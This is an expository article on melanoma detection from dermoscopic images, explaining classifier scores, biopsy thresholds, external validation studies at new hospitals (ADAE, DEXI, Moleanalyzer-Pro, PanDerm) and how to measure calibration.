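# Melanoma Detection from Dermoscopic Images at New Hospitals: Calibration, Uncertainty and Referral to Dermatologists

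## Melanoma, dermoscopy and what a classifier's score means

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment, and it has the highest death rate of all skin cancers. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) estimate that the USA and Europe together have about 220,000 cases and 37,000 deaths a year. Most patients survive melanoma that is found early. Doctors therefore examine suspicious moles through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. Over the past decade, research groups have trained neural networks to detect melanoma in photographs taken through it.

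Most of the training photographs come from a few clinics. A hospital considering such a network usually has different cameras, patients and referral habits, so the network's accuracy and stated confidence can both change there. Anyone judging that change first needs to understand what the network's score means.

### From the skin to a diagnosis

A dermatoscope has a magnifying lens and a light, and suppresses reflection from the skin's surface with either a film of liquid or crossed polarising filters. Dermoscopy means examining or photographing a lesion with this instrument, which reveals colours and structures in the upper layers of the skin that the naked eye cannot see. Combalia and colleagues put expert dermatologists' accuracy for melanoma at about 71% with the naked eye and 90% with a dermatoscope.

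A doctor can suspect melanoma from dermoscopy but needs a biopsy to confirm it or rule it out, which usually means cutting out the whole lesion. For histopathology, a laboratory then fixes the tissue in formaldehyde and mounts thin slices of it on slides, which a pathologist examines under a microscope. If the lesion is a melanoma, doctors use its thickness, measured on the slide, to stage the disease and decide how much more skin to remove.

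A doctor can miss a melanoma or remove a harmless mole. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) identifies early melanomas that look harmless as the main danger. Some are small, lack the typical structures or resemble nevi (ordinary moles), and a patient sent home with one loses the time in which removal would have been simple. Removing a benign nevus leaves a wound and a scar, causes days or weeks of worry and adds to a pathologist's work. These harms add up because benign lesions are much more common than melanomas. More intensive surveillance does not always help. Pham and colleagues describe a 2025 randomised trial of 315 adults at high risk, in which total-body photography and dermoscopy every six months led to more excisions and biopsies than usual care. Costs rose, and over two years doctors found similar numbers of malignant tumours in both groups. The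 programme combined several measures and relied on junior clinicians, so these results can't be attributed to any one measure.

### From an image to a score

The classifiers in question are mostly convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The last layer boils everything down to one number z for each possible diagnosis, and a formula called the softmax converts these numbers into scores:

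score for diagnosis k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With only two options, a z of 2 for melanoma and 0 for "other" gives melanoma a score of 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88.

Training determines the filters. In *BCN20000*, Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and trained them further on dermoscopic images with known diagnoses. They cropped, flipped or recoloured each image at random so that the network would not depend on incidental details. For every image they computed the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct diagnosis, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the network's weights slightly to reduce the cross-entropy,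 for up to 130 passes through the data.

The softmax ensures that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but that doesn't make the 0.88 an 88% chance of melanoma. Training with cross-entropy pushes the scores towards the true frequencies, but only those in the training images, and a large network can partly memorise these images. Once it classifies them all correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1, without becoming more accurate on new patients. Developers also change the frequencies on purpose. Melanomas made up 23% of the Barcelona training images and vascular lesions 1%, but Hernández-Pérez and colleagues sampled the images so that all eight diagnoses appeared equally often during training. This helps the network learn to recognise rare diseases, but it also teaches the network the wrong base rates.

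Competitions have also done little to encourage sound probabilities. In the 2019 contest of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which maintains the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, teams submitted a confidence between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis. Combalia and colleagues, who ran the contest, ranked the entries by the accuracy of the final diagnoses, averaged over the disease categories, so teams were not penalized for exaggerated confidences.

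### The image collections

Much of the research on melanoma classifiers uses the same few public image collections, which differ considerably in their patients and in how doctors established the diagnoses.

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 dermoscopic images, including 1,113 of melanoma, from a referral centre for high-risk patients in Vienna and a primary-care skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Histopathology confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses; the others were based on follow-up, expert agreement or microscopy of living skin. The dataset excludes lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so it contains fewer unclear cases than a working clinic would see.

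BCN20000, the Barcelona collection, holds 18,946 dermoscopic images of 5,583 lesions from a hospital that receives difficult cases from its region. It includes lesions on nails and mucosa, and lesions too large for the dermoscope's field of view.

SIIM-ISIC 2020 is the largest of the group. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes its 33,126 dermoscopic images from 2,056 patients on three continents, with 584 melanomas (1.8%). In the full dataset, 94% of lesions had no biopsy. Most contributors counted a lesion without a biopsy as benign if experts agreed that it was or if it showed no malignant change over at least six months.

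*7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets* (Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Derm7pt dataset. It contains over 2,000 clinical and dermoscopic photographs and the features of the seven-point checklist, which dermatologists use to score suspicious lesions.

The last two collections contain no dermoscopic images. For *PAD-UFES-20* (2020), Pacheco, Lima and colleagues collected 2,298 smartphone photographs from a free treatment programme in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, of which only 52 show melanoma. Diverse Dermatology Images, as presented in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), consists of 656 clinical photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics, chosen to represent both light and dark skin.

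### One clinic with 1,000 lesions

The standard measures are easiest to follow on a single invented clinic. Its doctors photograph 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. The prevalence, the share of examined lesions that are melanoma, is therefore 2%, close to that of SIIM-ISIC 2020 and far below the 11% of HAM10000. A classifier gives every lesion one of four scores:

| Score | Lesions | Melanomas | Other lesions |
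|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.125% | 800 | 1 | 799 |

To act on the scores, the clinic needs an operating threshold, a score above which it flags a lesion. If it chooses 5%, it flags the 100 lesions in the first two rows, including 18 of the 20 melanomas. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas flagged, is 90%. Specificity, the share of other lesions correctly not flagged, is 898 out of 980, or 92%. If the clinic raises the threshold to 20% with the same classifier, specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity falls to 50%.

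Doctors can be measured the same way. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled studies that followed patients forward in time and found a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.3% for dermatologists with a dermatoscope. At the invented clinic, that would mean about 16 melanomas found and 242 false alarms. The comparison favors the invented classifier because most of those studies included only lesions that already looked suspicious, which are harder to tell apart. Doctors also differ in how suspicious a lesion must look before they call it melanoma. In a meta-analysis that Pham and colleagues cite, experienced dermatologists reached 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity, while primary care physicians raised fewer false alarms (91.3% specificity) but missed about half the melanomas (49.5%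 sensitivity).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen other lesion. The clinic has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. The melanoma scores higher in 17,683 of them, and the two tie in 1,574. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 18,470 / 19,600, or 0.94. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would not change it.

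Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The classifier in the table is perfectly calibrated because the proportion of melanomas in each row equals the predicted probability, which is 50% in the first row, 10% in the second, and so on. Real classifiers deviate from this, and the expected calibration error summarizes the deviations in one number.

The probability that a flagged lesion is a melanoma depends on prevalence. Of the 100 flagged lesions, 18 are melanomas. At a referral centre where 200 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the classifier would flag about 247 at the same sensitivity and specificity, of which 180, or 73%, would be melanomas.

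### When a biopsy is worth it

The 5% threshold above was no accident. Let p be the probability that a given lesion is a melanoma, C_FP the cost of a needless biopsy (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed melanoma (a false negative). "Cost" covers harm of every kind, measured against the right decision for that lesion. A biopsy is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the lesion alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when

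(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If one missed melanoma counts as much as 19 needless biopsies, then p* = 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. Out of 20 lesions with a 5% risk each, one is a melanoma on average. Biopsying all 20 then leads to 19 needless biopsies, while biopsying none misses one melanoma, which counts the same.

Under the rule, the clinic biopsies the lesions in the first two rows of the table. This leads to 82 needless biopsies and two missed melanomas. Counting each missed melanoma as 19 needless biopsies, the total is 120. Biopsying only the first row would give a total of 200, as would biopsying the first three. No other cutoff in the table gives a total below 120.

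The 19 is a value judgement that can't be derived from the images. A ratio of 99 to 1 would lower the threshold to 1%, and a ratio of 9 to 1 would raise it to 10%. The formula also assumes only two options, whereas a clinic can photograph the lesion again in three months or use deferral, which means withholding the classifier's answer and sending the lesion to a dermatologist. The formula can still be used to work out how a given threshold weighs missed melanomas against needless biopsies. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues list two studies in which commercial classifiers reported a score between 0 and 1 and called a lesion melanoma, or malignant, at 0.5 or above. If those scores were probabilities and the call decided whether to biopsy, a threshold of 0.5 would treat a missed melanoma as no worse than a needless biopsy, which few doctors would accept. The threshold is defensible only if a score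 of 0.5 corresponds to a much lower real risk, in which case the score is not a probability.

### The right order with the wrong probabilities

The rule compares p with p*, so p must match the actual probability of melanoma. Suppose the clinic's classifier had been trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, and was well calibrated for that mix. The clinic sees 49 other lesions for every melanoma. By Bayes' rule, the balanced training multiplies the odds of melanoma, p / (1 − p), by 49 for every lesion. The four scores in the table become 98%, 84%, 33% and 5.8%. The lesions keep the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but every lesion now scores above the 5% threshold. The rule therefore sends all 1,000 lesions for biopsy, although 980 of them are not melanomas.

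Scores that are too low lead to missed melanomas. Dividing the odds by ten lowers the scores in the first two rows to 9% and 1%. Only the first 20 lesions then get a biopsy, so ten melanomas stay in place and the cost rises from 120 to 200.

Even a classifier that ranks lesions perfectly can miss every melanoma if its scores fall below the biopsy threshold. If it scores all 20 melanomas between 2% and 4% and the other 980 lesions below 1%, its AUROC is 1, but the rule biopsies nobody and misses all 20. A threshold of 1.5% would have selected exactly the melanomas, but the clinic could only discover that by collecting its own confirmed diagnoses.

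In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) trained a network on HAM10000 and set its threshold on test images from the same collection, where it detected 68% of the malignant lesions. With the same threshold, it detected only 4%, or about four of 98 cancers, in an early version of Diverse Dermatology Images with 440 photographs. Its ranking also worsened, with its AUROC falling from 0.92 to 0.65, but that was still the best of the three classifiers they tested. A second network, DeepDerm, ranked the lesions little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53, yet at its own threshold it detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. The HAM10000 network was trained on dermoscopic images and tested on smartphone photographs taken from about 15 centimetres away, a much bigger change than moving from one dermoscopy clinic to another.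 Daneshjou and colleagues nevertheless attribute its missed cancers to a threshold that did not suit the new images.

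## Testing a classifier at hospitals it was not trained on

External validation means testing a fixed classifier on patients from a site that supplied no training data. This shows a hospital how many melanomas the classifier would have flagged among its own patients, and how many false alarms it would have raised. The hospital needs to know this before the classifier's scores influence anyone's care.

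### Designing the test

The hospital first freezes everything that affects the result: the network's weights, the software version, the image processing and the operating threshold. If it picks the threshold after seeing the results, it will pick one that happens to suit those lesions, and the classifier will probably do worse on the next ones. A software update during the test splits the results between versions. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues include a study of a commercial classifier that changed version partway through, so the study's two clinics produced four separate results, one based on only 18 melanomas.

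The hospital then enrols every eligible lesion in the order patients arrive. Eligibility should match the intended use, because the choice of benign lesions can change specificity a great deal. Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, tested a commercial classifier called DEXI on high-risk patients in Barcelona; one of the team works for the manufacturer, Canfield Scientific. At the lowest of three preset thresholds, DEXI classified as benign 76% of the 2,616 nevi that doctors had kept under observation, but only 47% of the 262 nevi that they had removed. Doctors tend to remove the nevi that look most like melanoma, and the classifier seems more likely to mistake these nevi for melanoma too. A study of removed nevi alone would have reported a specificity of only 47%.

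Each patient's images must all be used either to set the threshold or to test the classifier. Photographs of the same mole resemble each other, and different moles on the same person often do too, so splitting a patient's images between the two sets makes the test too easy. The resemblance also makes the result more uncertain, because ten lesions from one patient provide less information than ten lesions from ten patients. One way to account for this is to bootstrap by patient. A computer draws patients at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the sensitivity. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

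Sensitivity should be measured per lesion. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues criticise a study that measured it per patient, so someone with several melanomas counted as a success if the examiner found any one of them.

The reference diagnosis also needs to be defined in advance. Histopathology is the obvious choice, but a hospital can't cut out every harmless mole. If it biopsies only the lesions the classifier flags, it won't find the melanomas the classifier misses, a form of verification bias. At the invented clinic with 1,000 lesions, the two melanomas below the 5% threshold would go undetected, and sensitivity would appear to be 18 out of 18. Lesions without a biopsy need follow-up long enough to reveal a melanoma, or at least a careful second look. For the 2019 ISIC challenge, Combalia and colleagues accepted a lesion without a biopsy as benign on the basis of monitoring, microscopy of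 living skin or the unanimous opinion of at least three experts. They excluded borderline melanocytic lesions, which made the test somewhat easier than clinical practice.

Pathologists should not see the classifier's score. Whether they should know the dermatologist's opinion is less clear, because in routine care they usually do. Nine of the 11 studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed don't report whether the pathologists knew it.

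A study at several hospitals needs to report results for each one, because pooling them can inflate the AUROC. Suppose hospital A contributes 90 melanomas and 10 other lesions, and hospital B contributes 10 melanomas and 90 others. A classifier that only recognises each hospital's camera gives every lesion from A a score of 0.8 and every lesion from B a score of 0.2. Within each hospital all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled data contain 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a melanoma and another lesion. The melanoma scores higher in 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs and ties in 1,800. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

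### The 2019 ISIC challenge

For the 2019 challenge, 64 teams trained classifiers on 25,331 images from the Vienna and Barcelona collections. Combalia and colleagues tested the entries on 8,238 further images. The best entry reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. Other entries also did worse on the Barcelona images, by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Mean AUROC fell less, from 0.981 to 0.907.

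This gap shows how much harder one centre's images were than another's, because both centres had supplied training images. The classifiers had been trained on thousands of lesions from Barcelona. People often cite the gap as the drop in performance from moving to a new hospital, but a hospital that supplied no training images might see a larger or smaller drop. Combalia and colleagues also separated training and test images by lesion, which is weaker than separating them by patient.

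The median entry scored 68% on the Vienna images and 42% on the Barcelona images. Part of this gap came from diseases absent from the training data, but leaving them out raised the Barcelona score only to 49%. Dermatologists also found the test images hard. In a sample from the whole test set, 18 experts recognised 56% of the nevi, while the three best algorithms recognised 76%.

Results at the two centres were much closer for melanoma alone. The 25 best entries recognised on average 70% of the Barcelona melanomas, and between 68% and 75% of those from three image sources within the Vienna collection. They did far worse in Barcelona on other diagnoses, recognising 42% of benign keratoses (harmless, often scaly growths), against 75% to 80% at the same three sources, and 43% of vascular lesions, against 82% to 99%. Balanced accuracy gives each diagnosis the same weight, so these failures lower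 it as much as missed melanomas would, and a hospital that wants only a melanoma detector can learn little from its 23-point drop.

Pooling results can hide a classifier's failure on images from one source. On another source within the Vienna collection, the same 25 entries classified 99% of the nevi correctly but recognised none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute this to the uneven distribution of the two diagnoses across the sources. The classifiers may have learned to treat the look of those images as a sign of a nevus, much like the invented classifier that recognises the camera. Alternatively, the source may have contained only a handful of melanomas.

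### ADAE at eight German hospitals

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) provides a much cleaner test. Heinlein and colleagues tested ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), the open-source classifier that won the 2020 ISIC challenge. ADAE combines the outputs of 90 convolutional networks, some of which also use the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Its developers trained it only on public ISIC images. Heinlein and colleagues did not retrain it, and they first checked that their copy reproduced the published AUROC on the challenge data.

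Between April 2021 and March 2023, dermatologists at eight German university hospitals photographed 1,910 lesions from 1,716 patients. They suspected melanoma in every lesion and removed them all, so every diagnosis came from histopathology, which found 750 melanomas. The study excluded lesions under nails, near the eye or close to identifying marks such as tattoos. Very few patients had dark skin.

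The dermatologists took six photographs of each lesion, changing the angle, the position and the polarisation of the light. ADAE scored all six, and Heinlein and colleagues combined the scores into one. Combining them raised the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.916, so a hospital that takes a single photograph should expect the lower figure. Both figures are higher than the 0.858 found in PROVE-AI, an earlier prospective study of ADAE.

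Heinlein and colleagues used the 339 lesions from hospital 8, which had its own camera setup, to choose a threshold at which ADAE detected at least 85% of that hospital's 97 melanomas. They then applied the threshold unchanged to the other seven hospitals, where ADAE detected 602 of 653 melanomas (92.2%) and correctly classified 618 of 918 other lesions as not melanoma (67.3%). Sensitivity was seven points above the target, which presumably lowered specificity. Chance could explain much of the gap. If the threshold caught 83 of the 97 melanomas at hospital 8, the true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere between 77% and 91%. Differences between the hospitals may account for the rest.

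| Hospital | Lesions | Melanomas | ADAE's AUROC | ADAE's sensitivity | ADAE's specificity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 567 | 245 | 0.901 | 91.4% | 63.0% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 265 | 123 | 0.922 | 89.1% | 72.9% | 70.9% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 66 | 39 | 0.775 | 89.7% | 33.3% | 92.3% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 215 | 93 | 0.937 | 95.9% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
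| 5 | 106 | 31 | 0.932 | 90.3% | 80.0% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| 6 | 176 | 67 | 0.890 | 88.1% | 66.1% | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| 7 | 176 | 55 | 0.934 | 95.7% | 68.7% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

Hospital 3 was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.775 for ADAE, compared with 0.921 at the other six hospitals combined. ADAE's sensitivity there was normal, but it wrongly flagged 18 of the 27 lesions that were not melanomas, which a report of sensitivity alone would not have shown.

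The low AUROC at hospital 3 may be due to chance. The comparison has a p-value of 0.013, but Heinlein and colleagues singled out the worst of seven hospitals after seeing the results, and a simple correction for seven comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.09. The low specificity is harder to attribute to chance. The classifier cleared 9 of the 27 lesions that were not melanoma, which gives a 95% interval for specificity of 19% to 52%, well below the 68% at the other hospitals. Patients at hospital 3 were slightly older and had larger lesions, and 10.6% of the lesions lacked pigment, against 2.1% elsewhere. Heinlein and colleagues think these differences may explain the result. But 10.6% of 66 is only seven lesions, so missing pigment can't have caused most of the 18 false alarms.

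Across the hospitals, ADAE detected 95% of the melanomas wider than 6 mm but only 55 of the 76 smaller ones (72%). The dermatologists recognised 35 of the 76 (46%).

Overall, the dermatologists recognised 479 of the 653 melanomas (73.4%) and correctly judged that 760 of the 918 other lesions were not melanoma (82.8%). They had examined the patients in person, though not all had finished their specialist training. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.8% for ADAE (95% interval 77.9% to 81.4%) and 78.1% for the dermatologists (76.0% to 80.2%), so any overall advantage is small.

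Heinlein and colleagues also report p-values as low as 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵, the smallest value that their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gives for 1,000 pairs. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, so the test apparently compared those samples with each other. Drawing more samples would have made the p-values smaller without adding any patients, so the intervals are the better guide.

ADAE was most useful where the dermatologists were unsure. They rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Among the 571 lesions rated 1 to 3, they recognised 101 of 188 melanomas and ADAE recognised 164. ADAE's 63 extra melanomas came with 32 extra false alarms, or about one for every two extra melanomas. Among lesions rated 5, ADAE found 17 more melanomas than the dermatologists and raised 37 more false alarms, or about two for every extra melanoma. The dermatologists had higher balanced accuracy in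 that group, at 89.9% compared with 82.0% for ADAE.

These comparisons concern the diagnosis that each dermatologist wrote down, but the doctors removed all the lesions regardless of diagnosis. If the seven hospitals had removed only the lesions ADAE flagged, they would have avoided 618 needless excisions and left 51 melanomas in place, which is about 12 avoided excisions per missed melanoma. A clinic that counts one missed melanoma as heavily as 19 needless biopsies should not use ADAE this way.

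Heinlein and colleagues point out that ADAE, the dermatologists or both correctly classified 95.4% of the melanomas and 90.7% of the other lesions. Combining them helps less than this suggests, because no simple rule achieves both figures. Removing a lesion when either diagnosis is melanoma catches 95.4% of the melanomas but spares only 545 of the 918 other lesions (59.4%). Removing it only when both diagnoses are melanoma spares 90.7% of the other lesions but catches only 458 melanomas (70.1%).

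### How many melanomas a test needs

A classifier that finds 19 of 20 melanomas has the same observed sensitivity as one that finds 190 of 200, namely 95%. The first result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 76% to 99%, the second with about 91% to 97%. These 95% intervals come from Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of melanomas, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval's width depends mainly on n, and a hospital needs roughly four times as many melanomas to halve it.

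A poor classifier can pass a test that includes only a few melanomas. Suppose a hospital accepts any classifier that finds at least 19 of 20 melanomas. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 85% would still pass about 18% of the time, although it misses 15 melanomas in 100, three times as many as a 95% result suggests.

At a prevalence of 2%, a clinic must enrol about 1,000 lesions to get 20 melanomas and about 10,000 to get 200. At the seven German test hospitals, 42% of the suspicious lesions were melanomas, so about 480 such lesions would be enough to get 200. Enrolling only lesions that doctors already suspect can therefore give a precise estimate of sensitivity with far fewer patients, but it can't show how many ordinary moles the classifier would flag. Splitting the results into subgroups can still leave too few melanomas in some of them. Even Heinlein and colleagues had only 11 melanomas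 on palms and soles.

### Prospective studies and marketed classifiers

Prospective studies often preselect lesions. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, nine of the 11 studies enrolled only lesions that looked suspicious, pigmented or melanocytic, which the team rated as a high risk of bias. They also criticized nine studies for reducing the task to melanoma or not melanoma, because a clinic has to tell many diseases apart.

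Across the pooled results, the classifiers averaged 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity, slightly above the dermatologists' averages, but individual sensitivities ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues took simple averages, so a result with 18 melanomas counted as much as one with 140. Only five studies supplied figures for classifiers working alone, and four of the ten results came from the study whose software changed partway through. The averages exclude ADAE's German results because Heinlein and colleagues ran the classifier after the images had been collected. Because the results are so few and vary so widely, the averages are a poor guide to how any one product would perform at a given hospital.

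Three of the studies tested classifiers and dermatologists on the same patients. In all three, the classifiers had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity, the reverse of the pattern in Germany. The choice of threshold probably explains part of this. One of the comparisons is also uneven because the study counted a dermatologist's decision to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma, which lowered the dermatologists' specificity to 29.3%.

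Foundation models, a newer kind of classifier, do better in some comparisons. These large networks first learn from images without diagnoses and then need relatively few labelled ones. One of them, PanDerm, was trained on over two million skin images from 11 institutions. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports that PanDerm outperformed clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from images taken over time.

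*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot et al., 2026) compared PanDerm with 652 physicians on 1,117 cases, which deliberately included rare and atypical lesions. The physicians judged 100 cases at a time. PanDerm, given only dermoscopic images, chose the correct one of nine diagnostic categories in 72.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% for physicians with more than ten years of experience and 56.7% for an older convolutional network.

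PanDerm looked stronger when it only had to separate benign from malignant lesions. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, its AUROC was 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. At the threshold used, its specificity was 94% and its balanced accuracy was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, with roughly three in ten malignant lesions missed. Judging by its AUROC, a lower threshold would probably have caught more.

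A second version of PanDerm, which also received clinical photographs and patient data, did worse, scoring 66.3% on the nine categories. Anriot and colleagues, quoted in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026), suspect this was because the training photographs were close-ups and the test photographs showed the skin from further away. Many of the malignant lesions that both versions missed seemed to be on the hands and feet. The test used selected cases on an online platform, so its percentages do not predict how often PanDerm would be right in a hospital's ordinary clinic.

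The weakest recent result comes from Moleanalyzer-Pro, a product already in use. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested it at two Australian general practices that specialise in skin cancer. The doctors, who all had more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, photographed and removed 373 lesions they suspected were melanoma. They requested the classifier's score only after the consultation, so it couldn't influence them.

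At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, Moleanalyzer-Pro flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas (63%) and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (54%). Melanomas made up 31% of all lesions and 38% of those flagged. They still made up 23% of the lesions it cleared, which is far too high a risk to leave those lesions alone. The AUROC was 0.615 at one practice and 0.602 at the other, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

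Studies of the same product in Europe and North America report sensitivities of 82% to 97% and specificities of 79% to 89%. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images, which the manufacturer has not published, may suit Australian patients poorly. The melanomas in their study were also very early, with 85 of the 114 confined to the outermost layer of the skin (in situ) and none of the others thicker than 1 mm.

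The Barcelona results for DEXI help in judging these explanations. DEXI cleared only 47% of the nevi that doctors had removed, so a specificity of 54% among removed lesions in Australia is not surprising. The low sensitivity there is harder to explain, because at the same threshold DEXI flagged 102 of 117 melanomas (87%) in Barcelona, even though 70% of them were in situ and the invasive ones had a median thickness of 0.5 mm. However, the patients differed, and the Barcelona test may not have been fully external, because the same hospital published BCN20000, an image collection that developers elsewhere use for training.

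Serra-García and colleagues found that DEXI missed 15 of 117 melanomas, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Its sensitivity for all malignant lesions together was 94.9%, almost the same as the 95.0% it had reached on its original test set. That similarity made its threshold seem to have carried over, but the malignant lesions also included 217 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, two other types of skin cancer, and DEXI flagged 215 of those. A sensitivity of 94.9% for melanoma would have meant about six missed melanomas.

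## Measuring whether the probabilities are right

A clinic that biopsies every lesion with at least a 5% risk of melanoma needs a classifier whose predicted risks match how often such lesions turn out to be melanoma. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't show whether they match. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, tested ADAE, a classifier that combines 90 networks, on 603 lesions that dermatologists in New York and New Jersey had decided to biopsy. A threshold chosen for 95% sensitivity on the 2020 ISIC challenge images gave 96.8% sensitivity on these patients, so the threshold carried over well. But ADAE's output is the average of the logarithms of its networks' scores, and this averaging doesn't make it a probability.

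If two networks score a lesion 0.9 and 0.001, their ordinary average is 0.45, while averaging the logarithms gives 0.03, which is a large difference to anyone who reads the score as a risk. Marchetti and colleagues tried both ways of combining ADAE's scores on the challenge images and got AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.950, so the choice made no difference to the contest, which ranked entries by AUROC. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (2020), the developers' own account, also reports the winning result as an AUROC.

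### The calibration plot

To draw a calibration plot, a hospital sorts its lesions by score and divides them into groups. For each group, it plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share that turned out to be melanoma on the vertical axis. A point on the diagonal means the two are equal. The classifier overstates the risk for groups below the diagonal and understates it for groups above.

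The invented clinic with 1,000 lesions and 20 melanomas provides four points. The last column below gives the classifier's scores after balanced training, which multiplied the odds of melanoma by 49.

| Lesions | Melanomas | Observed share (95% interval) | Correct score | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% (30% to 70%) | 50% | 98% |
| 80 | 8 | 10% (5% to 19%) | 10% | 84% |
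| 100 | 1 | 1% (0.2% to 5.4%) | 1% | 33% |
| 800 | 1 | 0.125% (0.02% to 0.7%) | 0.125% | 5.8% |

All four points lie on the diagonal for the correct scores and far below it after balanced training. A plot of log-odds is easier to read than one with ordinary axes, which squeeze the 900 lowest-risk lesions into one corner, close to the 5% threshold that matters most.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls calibration plots with confidence intervals the key tool for checking whether predicted probabilities are right. It also describes fitting a smooth curve through the individual predictions and outcomes instead of grouping them. The curve avoids arbitrary group boundaries, but its shape depends on the smoothing method.

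### Intercept and slope

The simplest summary of the plot is the ratio of observed to expected melanomas, where the expected number is the sum of all the scores. After balanced training, the clinic's scores add up to about 167 melanomas, but the clinic has 20, so the ratio is 0.12.

The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. If p is a lesion's score and π its real risk, logistic regression finds the number a that best fits the diagnoses in

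log(π / (1 − π)) = a + log(p / (1 − p))

The value of a is negative when the scores are too high on average and positive when they are too low. For the classifier with balanced training, a is −log 49, or −3.89.

The calibration slope, b, comes from a second regression:

log(π / (1 − π)) = c + b × log(p / (1 − p))

A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. With c at 0 and b at 0.5, lesions scored 90% have a real risk of 75%, and lesions scored 0.1% have a real risk of about 3%. The second error is more worrying for a clinic whose threshold is 1% or 2%, because the clinic would send those patients home. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close to the average.

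The calibration slope should be read together with the intercept. Balanced training shifts every lesion's log-odds by the same amount, so the slope stays at exactly 1 even though the clinic biopsies all 1,000 lesions. Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), found that 30 of 40 papers that used the calibration slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

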